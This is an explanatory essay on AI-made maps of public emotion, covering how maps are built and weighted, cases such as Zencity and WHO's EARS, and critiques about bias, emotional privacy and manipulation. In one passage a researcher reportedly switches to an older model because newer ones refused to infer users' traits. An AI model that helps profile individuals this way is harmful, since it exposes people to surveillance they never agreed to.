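# Mapping public emotion with AI: risks of surveillance and targeting, and proposed limits

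## What an emotion map is and how one is made

An emotion map estimates how the people in a place or group feel, broken down by area, time or group. It is usually made from social media posts. Software scores each post for happiness, anger or some other emotion, ties it to a location, and averages the scores for each district or day. Maps can also use data from faces, voices and heart rates. The practice is older than today's AI. Large brands were already tracking consumer sentiment online when city governments began using the same data, which Axios (2019) reported as a new development. AI has mostly changed how much work a map takes and how many languages it can cover.

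Siriaraya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) mapped emotions in London for *A city-wide examination of fine-grained human emotions through social media analysis*. They collected about 2.18 million tweets with coordinates in Greater London, sent from September 2016 to August 2017. Removing automatic messages (weather stations, location check-ins) left 1.57 million, from some 180,000 users. Their software marked 3.8% of these as angry. They then matched the tweets to places on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and found that bus stops ranked highest for angry tweets nearby. Technion's *Where to Look for Happiness (and How Twitter Data Can Help!)* reports that anger was also high at public transport stations in a similar map of New York. The London team also tracked emotions by date. Fear rose to more than three times its daily average during the Westminster terrorist attack of March 2017.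 In San Francisco, which they mapped the same way, anger peaked around the Women's March in January 2017.

A map of emotion by district could serve quite different customers with the same numbers. A health service could send outreach workers to districts where anger stays high for weeks. An advertiser could promote taxi rides on screens at the bus stops where people are angriest. A police force could compare this week's map with last week's to decide where to post officers before a march.

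Zencity, an Israeli company, already sells local governments something close to an emotion map. Its product page, *Listen*, advertises a heat map of residents' comments across a city district, with every comment tagged by topic and tone. The company says its customers include more than 600 cities, counties and public safety agencies. Chicago's health department used its software for an overdose campaign. By Zencity's account, the department learned that the city's own messages made up only 19% of the local online conversation about fentanyl in the first half of 2022, and then aimed posts about test kits at people going to the Lollapalooza music festival. The police department of Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, signed up in December 2020. An officer there told CBS News, in *Several Minnesota Cities Using AI Tool To Monitor Residents' Social Media*, that the department hoped to raise positive sentiment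 towards itself. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Zencity strips personal information from its reports, but a Pittsburgh city councillor still called the practice surveillance.

Tools of this sort are dual-use, meaning they have both accepted and harmful uses. (Export law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civil and military or repressive uses.) The term applies to the tool, whichever customer does the harm. Police who learn that residents fear a station at night may simply get the lights fixed, and a health department could in principle use a map of anger to find which neighbourhood would tolerate losing its clinic.

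### Collecting the posts

The choice of platform biases the result. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) recommends X (formerly Twitter) for fast reactions to events, Reddit for longer discussion, and Google Maps reviews for opinions about a single building. A narrow keyword search misses people who use slang or never name the subject, while a broad one collects irrelevant posts, which a language model can filter out afterwards. The map-maker also has to decide how to count reposts, because a thousand reposts of one furious message might come from people who share the anger or from people who thought it was funny.

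Researchers used to have easier access to social media posts. For *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) gathered nearly 4.6 billion tweets from feeds that Twitter provided for research. Cerina (2025), whose *PoSSUM* describes a method for polling X users without asking them anything, paid $100 for every 10,000 posts. At that price, a collection the size of the London one would cost about $21,800, a large expense for a doctoral student but a small one for a police force. Commercial services avoid some of this difficulty through contracts. Zencity, for example, has a data partnership with the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, and it also uses local news, reviews and the service requests that residents send to their city.

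Mapmakers also have to decide how to handle automated accounts. The London team removed them by matching standard phrases. A University of Zurich project to track emotional responses to the pandemic and help document its toll on mental health built bot filtering into its design. Dodds and colleagues did not filter them out, and gave a tweet from the White House or the *New York Times* the same weight as anyone else's.

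### Three ways to score a text

Map-makers score text with word lists, with trained classifiers or with large language models.

The word list is the simplest. For their Hedonometer, an instrument for measuring the happiness of very large bodies of text, Dodds and colleagues merged the 5,000 commonest words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*), which gave 10,222 distinct words. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how each word made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9, and collected fifty ratings per word. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "the" 4.98 and "terrorist" 1.30. To score a text, multiply each listed word's frequency by its happiness score, add up the products, and divide by the total frequency:

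h(text) = (f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₙhₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here f is the number of times a word occurs in the text, h is its happiness score, and n is the number of different listed words in it.

Suppose that in one week the residents of each of two towns, Northby and Southby, use four words from the list a combined 100 times. The towns and counts are invented, but the word scores are real. The scores for "love", "hate" and "emergency" appear in *A Sentiment Analysis of Breast Cancer Treatment Experiences and Healthcare Perceptions* (2018), which applied the same list to tweets about cancer treatment.

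| Word | Happiness score | Uses in Northby (invented) | Uses in Southby (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 8.42 | 40 | 30 |
| food | 7.44 | 30 | 20 |
| emergency | 3.06 | 20 | 20 |
| hate | 2.34 | 10 | 30 |
| Sum of frequency × score | | 644.6 | 532.8 |
| Divided by 100 uses | | 6.45 | 5.33 |

Northby comes out happier by 1.12 points. If each town also uses the word "the" 400 times, the scores become 5.27 and 5.05, and the gap shrinks to 0.22, though nobody's feelings have changed. Dodds and colleagues therefore leave out words that score close to the neutral value of 5. Users choose how wide a band to leave out, so two maps of the same tweets can differ considerably in contrast.

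The formula takes no account of word order. "I hate leaving, I love it here" and "I love leaving, I hate it here" get the same score. One might hope that such accidents cancel out over millions of words, and many probably do, but some all point the same way. The makers of the New York map found a patch of anger around the Museum of Arts and Design, and then realised that people nearby were typing its initials, MAD. (One of them tells the story in ISRAEL21c's *We feel angry in subway stations, anxiety in wax museum*.)

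A trained classifier can do better here because it uses combinations of words. People label examples by hand, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its output matches their labels as closely as possible. Siriaraya and colleagues started with about 11,700 tweets that people had labeled for eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. Most of the six designs they tried represented each word as a list of 200 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each emotion and kept whichever design did best. None did well enough on surprise, so they left it off the map. More recently, *Temporal Shifts and Causal Interactions of Emotions in Social and Mass Media* (2026) applied a trained classifier for the same eight emotions to Japanese posts and news about the "Reiwa Rice Riot",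 a crisis over the price of rice.

Labelling texts accounts for most of the expense. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues note in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024) that classifiers often need tens of thousands of labelled texts, and that a traditional classifier tends to work only in the language it was trained on.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can label emotions with only an instruction in ordinary words. Rathje and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models which of several emotions "best represents the mental state of the person writing" a given tweet, and told them to answer with a number. They used simple prompts like this on texts in 12 languages, eight of them African, and supplied no training examples. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and classifiers tuned to a particular dataset still beat them on average. Much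 smaller models can now do this too. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, ran a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on local hardware. With no training for the task, it did about as well at naming emotions as a classifier they had trained on 5,760 labelled posts.

Language models detect emotion less accurately in some languages than in others. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers label nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. The models they tested did worst in the languages with the least digital text, but did better in those languages when the instructions were in English. Zencity still advertises more than 40 languages with automatic translation.

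A classifier is expensive to build but then costs almost nothing per post. A language model costs almost nothing to set up, but each post adds a charge, and Li points out that these charges add up over millions of posts. The language model is probably much cheaper for mapping one city during one tense week, but a classifier may still be cheaper for a permanent feed from a whole country. The lower setup cost matters most to small buyers, who no longer need a team of annotators to start.

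### Faces, voices and vital signs

Emotion recognition means inferring emotions from the body. The textbook *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025) covers the standard methods. To analyze a face, software locates key points such as the corners of the mouth, translates their movements into numbered "action units" (unit 12 is the pull of the lip corners in a smile), and matches the combination to an emotion. To analyze a voice, it measures qualities such as pitch and loudness. Electrodes can record signals from the heart, muscles and brain, and an optical sensor can detect the pulse from changes in how much light the skin absorbs.

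Engineers used to train a system for each channel and then another to combine them, partly because single channels had proved unreliable, since a smile can hide distress. With multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, they can skip this training. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) uses ready-made models without retraining them. One copy of the model gets up to eight still frames from a video clip, another gets the transcript, and a third gets five measurements of each stretch of speech (average pitch, variation in pitch, loudness, speed, and the length of the pause before it). Each copy writes notes that cite the frame, seconds or words they are based on. A further copy combines these notes with the five most similar clips from a library of about 114,000 labelled ones,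 and produces a description and a set of emotion labels. A checking step can send these back once for revision. When the system makes a mistake, Rashno and Zulkernine trace it to one of these steps and rewrite that step's instructions. The models they used have between 2 and 38 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Their system handles single clips of conversation, so making a map would require running it on many cameras and adding up the results. Placing those results on a map would be easier than with posts, because a fixed camera has a known location. The sample would also change, from people who chose to post to people who mostly didn't choose to walk past a camera.

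### What the score is a score of

Bagdon and colleagues distinguish between the emotion a person felt, the emotion they expressed in a post, and the emotion a reader perceives in it. A map can easily confuse these. They could compare all three because they recruited 1,101 people who together supplied 7,200 of their own posts and described the events behind them. Few map-makers can do this. Most training labels come from strangers, so most classifiers learn perceived emotion, which Muhammad and colleagues define as what most people would think the speaker might have felt. Even a classifier that scored perfectly against such labels would only match readers' impressions, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

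Agencies and laws often blur a further set of distinctions. Someone at a London bus stop might post, "Forty minutes. Whoever runs this route, I could strangle them."

- The *sentiment* is negative. Sentiment in the narrow sense is only the tone of the text: positive, negative or neutral.
- The *emotion* is anger, a response to something in particular, here the wait.
- The *mood* is unknown. A mood lasts longer than an emotion and need not be about anything, so a single post is poor evidence of it.
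- The *attitude* is hostile to the bus operator. Researchers call this stance, and it always has a target.
- The *intention*, what the person plans to do, is almost certainly to wait for the bus.

Tone and attitude often differ. Li gives the example of a post that expresses fear of COVID-19 but supports the lockdown. A map of tone would count the writer as discontented, even though they favour the policy. To get closer to attitude with a plain word list, *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016) uses "ambient happiness", the average score of the words that appear in the same tweets as a chosen word, such as a politician's name. But a sad tweet about a politician may be sympathetic, and Li advises treating stance as a separate task. As for mood, Dodds and colleagues say that their instrument responds to happiness of the moment, which they distinguish from a person's considered view of their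 life.

The term "sentiment analysis" makes it easy to confuse tone, emotion and attitude, because it can mean software that labels any of them. The Brooklyn Park officer explained that if someone wrote that they hated the police department, the tool would show negative sentiment. Hating the police is strictly an attitude, but a resident grieving over a shooting also writes in a negative tone and may have nothing against the police. A chart of tone alone would not separate the two. A department that wants to know residents' attitudes can ask them, as the San Diego Police Department does with a short survey, also through Zencity, on how residents feel about safety and what they want the police to address.

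Inferring intention from emotion is the more serious mistake. Knock LA, in *LAPD Is Using Israeli Surveillance Software That Can Track Your Phone*, describes promotional material for Tangles, a Cobwebs product that builds detailed files on people. The material advertises the ability both to monitor changes in a person's sentiment and to infer whether people are "likely perpetrators of violence". The scoring methods above do not justify that inference. An angry post is evidence of anger, but the great majority of angry people do not act on it. The EU's AI Act also groups emotion with intention, defining an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data.

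### Placing the posts and counting the people

Each scored post needs a location, and Li lists five ways to find one. The post may carry coordinates, which is the most precise method and the rarest. The author's profile may name a home town, or the text may mention a place. A review on Google Maps or Yelp is attached to a specific business. A multimodal model can also guess the location from road signs, shopfronts or building styles in a photograph. A profile gives the place where someone lives, whereas coordinates give the place where they were. Place names can also be ambiguous, since the United States has many Springfields. Li concludes that the evidence usually supports nothing finer than city or county level. Siriaraya and colleagues worked at a much finer scale, tying tweets to individual buildings and stops within a few metres, but only about 11% of London's mapped places had a tweet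 from even one user nearby.

A town's score depends on whether the map-maker counts posts or people. Suppose that a single account typed 20 of Southby's 30 uses of "hate". Without that account, the town's score would be 486.0 divided by 80, or 6.08, and most of the gap with Northby would be gone. Siriaraya and colleagues guarded against this by scoring each user first. Someone who sent one angry tweet and nine others in a day counted as 0.1 angry, and the city's anger for that day was the average over users. A study of vaccine attitudes that Li describes did the same with 29 million tweets. Counting posts measures the volume of talk, which is useful for tracking how intense an argument has become, for instance.

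Averaging over users still leaves out everyone who doesn't post. The standard remedy comes from opinion polling. Sort people into census groups by age, sex, income and so on, and give each group a weight:

weight = the group's share of the population / its share of the sample

Suppose under-30s make up 20% of a town's adults and 60% of its accounts (invented figures again). Each younger user then gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and each older user gets a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2. If the younger users average 5.0 on the happiness scale and the older users 6.5, the town's raw score is 5.6 and its weighted score is 6.2.

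*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) compared Twitter users in 2,041 US counties with the census. The median age was about 39 in the typical county and about 22 in its Twitter sample. The researchers used tweets to predict each county's heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and self-rated health, but standard weighting did not improve the predictions and often made them worse. Some groups had too few accounts for reliable weights, and the software used to estimate users' ages and incomes gave estimates that bunched towards the middle. Weighting helped after the researchers merged the small groups, smoothed the figures and spread the estimates back out. Weighting also cannot correct the results when people in a group who don't post feel differently from those who do. Zencity describes its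 surveys as "weighted to match your community" but makes no such claim for its social media feed.

Twitter accounts don't come with demographic data, so the map-maker has to guess it. Giorgi and colleagues estimated age, sex, income and education from the words people used. Cerina had a language model read the profile, picture and posts of each of 1,054 X users and choose the most likely age band, sex and past vote. Cerina used an older OpenAI model because newer versions refused too often to extract personal characteristics from the accounts. The weighted result correctly predicted the winner of 50 of the 51 contests in the 2024 US presidential election. A map that shows nothing smaller than a county may therefore rest on a table with one row per person. Giorgi and colleagues had such estimates for 6.06 million users and chose not to release them.

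## The case for mapping public emotion

Most people who defend emotion maps start with the shortcomings of surveys. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media* lists low response rates, high costs and questions that people find intrusive. A national poll also reaches too few people to give a figure for one county in one month, which a government needs in order to tell whether a policy it tried there made life better.

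Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, that social media can fill this gap cheaply. They point out that posts stay on file, so after a factory closes, a researcher can score what residents wrote the year before, when nobody had a reason to survey them. The researcher can also measure things that nobody was asking about then, such as whether people felt their lives were in balance.

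Researchers now study well-being using billions of tweets. Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, scored 2.6 billion tweets by US county. People expressed more satisfaction with their lives in rural counties and more happiness in urban ones, so earlier studies may have disagreed about rural life because they measured different things. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) uses an index built from about 10 billion tweets, with yearly figures for 61 countries.

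### Heart disease and angry tweets

Johannes Eichstaedt, a co-author of the World Happiness Report chapter, helped found the World Well-Being Project, a University of Pennsylvania group that studies well-being through the language of social media. For *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (2015), Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues started with 826 million tweets from 2009 and 2010. They kept the 148 million they could tie to one of 1,347 US counties, mostly through home towns in users' profiles. They then compared each county's language with its death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries.

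Counties whose users wrote more angry words had more of these deaths, but the correlation was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The team got better predictions by giving a statistical model all the words, phrases and topics at once. They trained it on nine tenths of the counties, used it to predict deaths in the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every county. The predictions correlated with the real death rates at 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a model using ten conventional factors, including income, smoking, diabetes and obesity. The tweets accounted for about 18% of the variation between counties and the conventional factors for about 13%.

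The typical Twitter user was then 31, too young to be at much risk. As Eichstaedt and colleagues put it, "The people tweeting are not the people dying." They suggest that young people's tweets reflect conditions shared with their older neighbours, and say that their results don't establish a cause.

In *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, Brown and Coyne (2018) reproduced these numbers from the team's published data and then tried the same analysis on suicide. They reasoned that if a county's mood affects its residents' health, the effect should be clearer in suicides than in a disease that develops over decades. But counties with angrier tweets had fewer suicides (a correlation of −0.17). Talk of hiking and of wonderful friends was associated with more suicides, and talk of baseball and binge drinking with fewer. The link between anger and heart disease also disappeared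 in the southern half of the country.

Brown and Coyne also found problems with the word lists. Eichstaedt and colleagues had dropped "love" from their list of words about good relationships because people mostly used it about things. When Brown and Coyne dropped "hate" from the list for bad relationships, that list's link with heart disease disappeared. A few people may also have had a large effect on the results for small counties. One swear word and its variants appeared 9,271 times in the tweets from Montgomery County, New York, and nine times in those from Jefferson County, Washington.

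Eichstaedt's team replied that the link between positive language and suicide disappears after adjusting for a county's elevation and how rural it is. Brown and Coyne weren't persuaded, because their point was that anyone with enough variables can find such links. They concluded that there was no good evidence that bulk analysis of tweets adds anything useful to our understanding of where people die of heart disease.

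Their criticism most weakens the idea that angry communities have more heart disease. It weakens the prediction itself less, since they reproduced it, although the tweets' advantage over the conventional factors only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In practice, a health department doesn't need tweets to learn how many people died, because it has the death certificates. The method would be useful where official figures are late or missing, or for measuring things that nobody records.

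*Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media* uses 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million users to predict opioid deaths by county, without searching for the names of drugs. The tweets predicted deaths better than demographic factors or access to healthcare did, and complaints of boredom and long working hours were among the language associated with more deaths. A health department could look into those complaints, but it can do little with a county's median age.

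### Rumours, disasters and complaints

Health agencies already use tools similar to emotion maps. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) built the Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening (EARS) platform. WHO reasoned that people start to speculate when they can't get answers from officials, so health authorities should find out early what people are asking. *World Health Organization's Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening Platform* (McGowan, 2022) defines social listening broadly enough to include detecting emotions, but EARS mainly sorted posts by topic.

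*Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform worked. From December 2020 to February 2022, it collected about 215 million posts, nearly half a million a day, from 30 countries in nine languages. The software started from keywords for each of 41 topics, then applied the topic labels to posts with similar wording. It set aside about two thirds of the posts as irrelevant. It also estimated whether the writer was a man, a woman or an institution, and whether the post contained a real question. Analysts got an alert when a topic's weekly volume rose at least 15% above its recent four-week average.

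The software often sorted posts incorrectly. On average, about 68% of the English posts it put under a topic belonged there, and only 45% of the Spanish ones did. White and colleagues, who include staff of WHO and of the company that supplied the platform, say it still alerted analysts to worries about vaccine side effects in particular countries. One of its busiest topics in the United Kingdom was "civil unrest". A health ministry has a fair reason to follow that topic during a lockdown, but an interior ministry would be just as interested in the same chart.

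South Africa has the best record of what officials did with such information. In *Managing an infodemic in the global south*, Combrink, Mkungeka and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 reports that a national working group wrote between 2021 and 2023. The group drew on call centres and WhatsApp as well as social media, which helps in a country where many people are offline. Its reports recorded 964 instances of misinformation, about a quarter of them concerning side effects, and recommended 573 actions. Health communicators translated the resulting messages into all the country's official languages, so the group's findings reached the people who write public advice. Combrink and colleagues did not evaluate the effects of that advice, so it is unknown whether it changed anyone's mind.

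Speed is a large part of the appeal, but it has misled people before. Google Flu Trends estimated flu from web searches and could detect an outbreak up to a week before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Eichstaedt and colleagues cited it in 2015 as a good example of digital epidemiology. Kjell and colleagues recount that its estimates had already reached nearly double the official figures in 2013, partly because it could not distinguish people with symptoms from people worried about bird flu. Google closed it later in 2015.

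In a disaster, maps of public emotion may be the best information officials have about how people are coping. *A novel surveillance approach for disaster mental health* proposes mapping distress from tweets, alongside the usual methods, to follow how people cope in different places. The maps left out everyone who tweeted in a language other than English or without a location, and the paper calls for checking them against proper measures of mental health. A disaster can also cut off power and phones, so the streets that look calmest on the map may be the ones where nobody can post. A relief agency would do well to treat a sudden stop in posts as a warning too.

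The democratic argument for mapping public emotion is that governments could learn what angers people between elections. Election results show which party people prefer, but almost nothing about which clinic or bus route has made them furious. Kjell and colleagues argue that continuous figures on well-being would help to hold governments to account and show them which policies work, and Mexico's national statistics office has built a prototype map. This argument seems right for a government that wants to respond. However, that government would still hear most from people who complain online, and if officials moved money towards the angriest districts, people would soon learn to post angrily.

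### Security and business

Security agencies argue that people do post threats in public and that no agency has the staff to read everything. The London tweets described earlier numbered about 4,300 a day after cleaning, which would take one officer twelve hours to read at ten seconds each. Reading only the 3.8% that the software marked as angry would take less than half an hour. On this view, the software only chooses what a person reads first, and the person makes the judgement.

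Anger is a poor filter for threats, though. Someone who has calmly decided to attack a building may write nothing angry, and that officer would spend much of the half hour reading angry posts about late buses. The argument works better for software that looks for threats directly. Even that use is hard to reconcile with a promise to report only on groups, since an officer who finds a credible threat needs to know who wrote it.

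Businesses have used this software the longest. They argue that customers grumble online without filing a complaint, and that a company that notices can fix the problem. The practice can be innocent. McGowan mentions a librarian who used social listening tools to learn what people were saying about her library. Firms add that users accepted the platform's terms and chose to speak in public. This argument is convincing for a restaurant review, which the writer wants strangers to read, but less so for a remark to friends on an open account. *A Twitter Eclipse of the Heart*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, reports that Eichstaedt once told an audience, "I can listen in to thousands of digital campfires." People at a campfire know that others can hear them, but they don't expect a researcher to be taking notes. The argument from consent barely works for cameras that read faces in the street.

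### The conditions defenders propose

Many defenders accept limits, and the most common is to report results only for groups. White and colleagues contrast public health with marketing, where the purpose can be to pick out individuals to target. The public EARS dashboard showed only aggregated, anonymised data, although WHO staff and selected partners were testing a private one with finer detail. Kjell and colleagues describe a rule that a county gets a score only if it has at least 100 users with at least 30 tweets each. Researchers chose those numbers to keep the scores stable, but a minimum group size also makes it harder to identify individuals.

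A rule about what map-makers can publish doesn't limit what data they keep. Kjell and colleagues expect the next generation of maps to follow the same users for months or years, because drawing a new random sample each month makes real changes hard to see. Making a better map of a county would then require keeping more data on each person in the sample.

Deletion also has drawbacks. A map-maker who kept only the county averages and deleted the posts would lose the ability to go back and ask new questions, which is one of the main attractions. Outsiders would also find the work harder to check. Brown and Coyne could test the heart disease study because the team had published word counts by county. But without the tweets, they couldn't tell whether people who wrote about hating something meant each other or things like Mondays.

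Asking each person for consent is realistic for small samples, such as the one Bagdon and colleagues recruited, but hardly possible for the 5.25 million users whose posts were used in *An Important Digital Commons*. *An Important Digital Commons* argues that researchers need access to such posts because the resulting estimates agree well with Gallup's polls and predict health and economic conditions better than the polls do. When individual consent is impractical, academics rely on outside review. A university board approved the heart disease study, for example, but such boards have no authority over a police force or an advertising company.

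WHO has issued ethical guidance on social listening in health emergencies, and University of Zurich's *New publication in BMJ Public Health* summarises a commentary on it by Zurich ethicists and WHO staff. They want agencies to be open about what they collect, to give affected communities a part in decisions, and to keep people in charge of the AI. They argue that if the public takes listening for surveillance, it may stop trusting health advice, which would defeat the purpose of listening. That argument will probably persuade a health ministry sooner than an appeal to privacy. But it is hard to limit what social listening is used for. *Social Listening and its Issues* objects that WHO's own list of purposes is open-ended. The list includes rumours and vaccination, but also climate change, gender equality and reproductive health, and it doesn't make clear what falls outside it.

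All of these conditions assume that useful mapping can be separated from harmful use. A health department must be able to get what it needs from figures about groups, and those figures must be of little help to anyone who wants to find, punish or manipulate particular people. This must remain true if the government changes or the company that holds the data is sold.

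## Three views of the danger: the tools fail, the tools work, the effects are small

Some people worry that the software behind emotion maps can't tell how anyone feels, so it will misjudge people more or less at random. Others expect it to become very good at recognizing feelings, and think that would be worse. Sceptics reply that both groups overestimate what anyone can do with the results. Most of these arguments began in debates about emotion recognition, and they apply only in part to maps made from posts.

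### The tools fail

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, argued that emotion recognition tools are unreliable when the Dutch data protection authority asked how to interpret the EU's ban on using them at work and in schools. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) point out that people often show feelings they don't have. Someone may look calm or amused in an argument because they want it to end. Expressions also differ between cultures, and a review of more than 1,000 studies by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found facial movements an unreliable guide to emotion, so on this account matching faces to emotions is largely guesswork.

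EPIC also reports that these systems link black people's faces to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when the expressions are identical. Employers, schools and police who rely on the output will treat people arbitrarily, and some groups worse than others. EPIC concludes that governments should ban emotion recognition in all contexts.

One of its examples is a microphone system for detecting aggression, of a kind that some American schools have installed. Its makers trained it in a Dutch pub district, and the news organisation ProPublica found in 2019 that coughing, cheering and loud laughter could set it off.

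ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, reached a similar conclusion after studying the Chinese market. It calls the technology pseudoscientific and campaigns to stop its design, development, sale and use, preferably before it becomes widespread. Privacy International's *Emotion recognition deployed in China's schools* notes that ARTICLE 19 wants a ban in China and everywhere else. Marda of ARTICLE 19 and Jakubowska of the network European Digital Rights objected when the draft of the EU's AI Act classed most emotion recognition as low-risk. They argued that legally allowing it on the European market would make a flawed technology look legitimate.

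The EU's final AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. It presumes other uses to be high-risk and allows them under conditions. Recital 44, one of the opening paragraphs that give the law's reasons, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, so the ban doesn't rest on inaccuracy alone.

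The argument applies less well to emotion maps than to cameras at job interviews. Nobody loses a job because of their district's average score, and averaging removes some of the random error. But a consistent bias would still do harm. If the software rated one dialect as angrier than another, districts where people speak that dialect would look angrier on the map, and police might send more patrols there.

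### The tools work

In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, Prégent (2026) asks what would be wrong with emotion recognition that never made a mistake. No such system exists, but Prégent imagines one that works in real time and on people of any culture, so that the usual complaints about error and bias don't apply.

In one scenario, a senior surgeon arrives at the hospital after a bad morning in a custody dispute. She looks calm, as she always does at work, and is glad to have her patients to think about. Then a screen linked to the hospital's monitors displays a message that she is not emotionally ready to proceed. The system blocks her from signing orders for surgery and offers her a talk about her well-being, to her colleagues' surprise. It has identified her feelings correctly, but she can no longer keep her divorce separate from her work, and her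 colleagues start to doubt the composure they used to rely on.

In another, a minister apologises on television after a teenager dies in a knife attack. Viewers scan her face with their phones and get a score of 10% for remorse. Commentators then discuss the score and pay little attention to what she said. Prégent accepts that the minister may not feel much. Police officers and doctors who often speak to bereaved families can't relive the grief each time. But the apology still needed to acknowledge the death, calm public anger and explain what would happen next.

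Marie and the minister have lost what Prégent calls emotional privacy, the ability to manage how easily others can tell what one feels. It is violated when nothing a person does with their face or voice changes what others conclude. Blushing doesn't violate it, and neither does a perceptive friend, because people who blush can still joke about it, change the subject or explain.

A related book chapter, Prégent's *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), explains why this would matter to everyone, not only the person on the screen. A teacher hides frustration to avoid discouraging a struggling pupil. Someone who is still irritated after a quarrel apologises sincerely because they have decided to put it behind them. Both acts work because the other person can't see the hidden feeling and has to judge by outward behaviour. If a device displayed the irritation,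 the apology would probably sound like a lie. A more accurate device would give people more reason to believe it over the speaker, so Prégent holds that the main ethical risks come from the technology's possible future accuracy rather than its present mistakes.

One objection is that manners would adapt, as they have to other technologies. Prégent replies that the new manners couldn't serve the same purpose, because nobody could commit to a stance before their feelings matched it. This seems too strong, since people already say "I'm still angry, but I'm sorry", and others accept it. The reply is more convincing in Marie's case, because she hadn't chosen to tell anyone anything.

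The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued that a street camera wrongs passers-by no more than a neighbour who watches from a window. One could say the same of a machine that reads faces, since people read faces all day. Prégent answers that people interpret each other tentatively and can ask or think again, whereas the machine gives a definitive result. She adds that small improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became smartphones. But she assumes, by definition, that a perfect system has already reached that point, so her argument is little help in judging a system that is right 80% of the time, the kind a regulator is likely to meet first.

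Marie's case also contains a less obvious error. The system correctly detects that she is upset, but that doesn't mean she will operate badly. The US Transportation Security Administration made the same mistake with SPOT, a $900 million programme that screened airline passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. As Prégent recounts, some of the stress may have been real, but it didn't reliably indicate a threat, and the programme singled out groups who tend to be more nervous around the authorities. The minister's case avoids this problem because viewers learn only that she feels little remorse, which is true, and her apology still fails.

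Prégent doesn't ask for a complete ban. Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) reports her view that the technology could help to detect neurological disorders early. In her thesis, she also allows for monitors that detect distress in dementia patients who can no longer say they are in pain. She accepts that travellers might consent to a brief emotional check at an airport, but she doesn't think a surgeon's consent would be enough, because colleagues and patients also depend on the surgeon's ability to stay composed. She would keep emotion readings out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity, however accurate the readings became.

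All these scenarios concern individuals. A district average reveals nothing about Marie, so a map endangers her emotional privacy only if somebody can infer individual residents' emotions from it. The worry about power applies more directly to maps. A city government that can see anger rising in a district before the residents have discussed it with each other can choose whether to fix the buses or send the police, and the residents won't know it had that choice.

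In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, an essay from July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney describe what AI surveillance could do to societies over decades. AI can now analyse the contents of people's communications, which used to require human analysts. People who expect to be monitored in this way will conform, they argue, and social attitudes will then stop changing. Same-sex relationships became accepted partly because some people had them even though the law and most of their neighbours condemned such relationships. The essay is about surveillance of named individuals, with cameras and fines, and an emotion map would be a small part of such a system. Schneier and Penney recommend banning facial recognition, limiting how long anyone may keep data, and breaking up the alliances between states and technology companies.

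### Hidden influence

Whoever holds the map may also want to change what people do. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, gives a widely used account of when this is wrong. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes alternatives, whereas manipulation leaves the choice formally open but influences the person without their noticing. The victim may lose money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, because the decision is no longer fully the person's own.

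Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites a report by journalists that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering this. The reported practice closely fits the definition of manipulation, because the teenager sees the advert without knowing why it appeared at that moment, and their low mood makes it likely to work.

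Other cases are harder to judge. The advertiser from the first section, who promotes taxi rides at the angriest bus stops, also hides why it chose those screens. But someone who has waited forty minutes for a bus has a good reason to take a taxi, so the advert probably doesn't exploit a weakness. A casino that sent free bets to people whose posts had turned hopeless would much more clearly be exploiting one.

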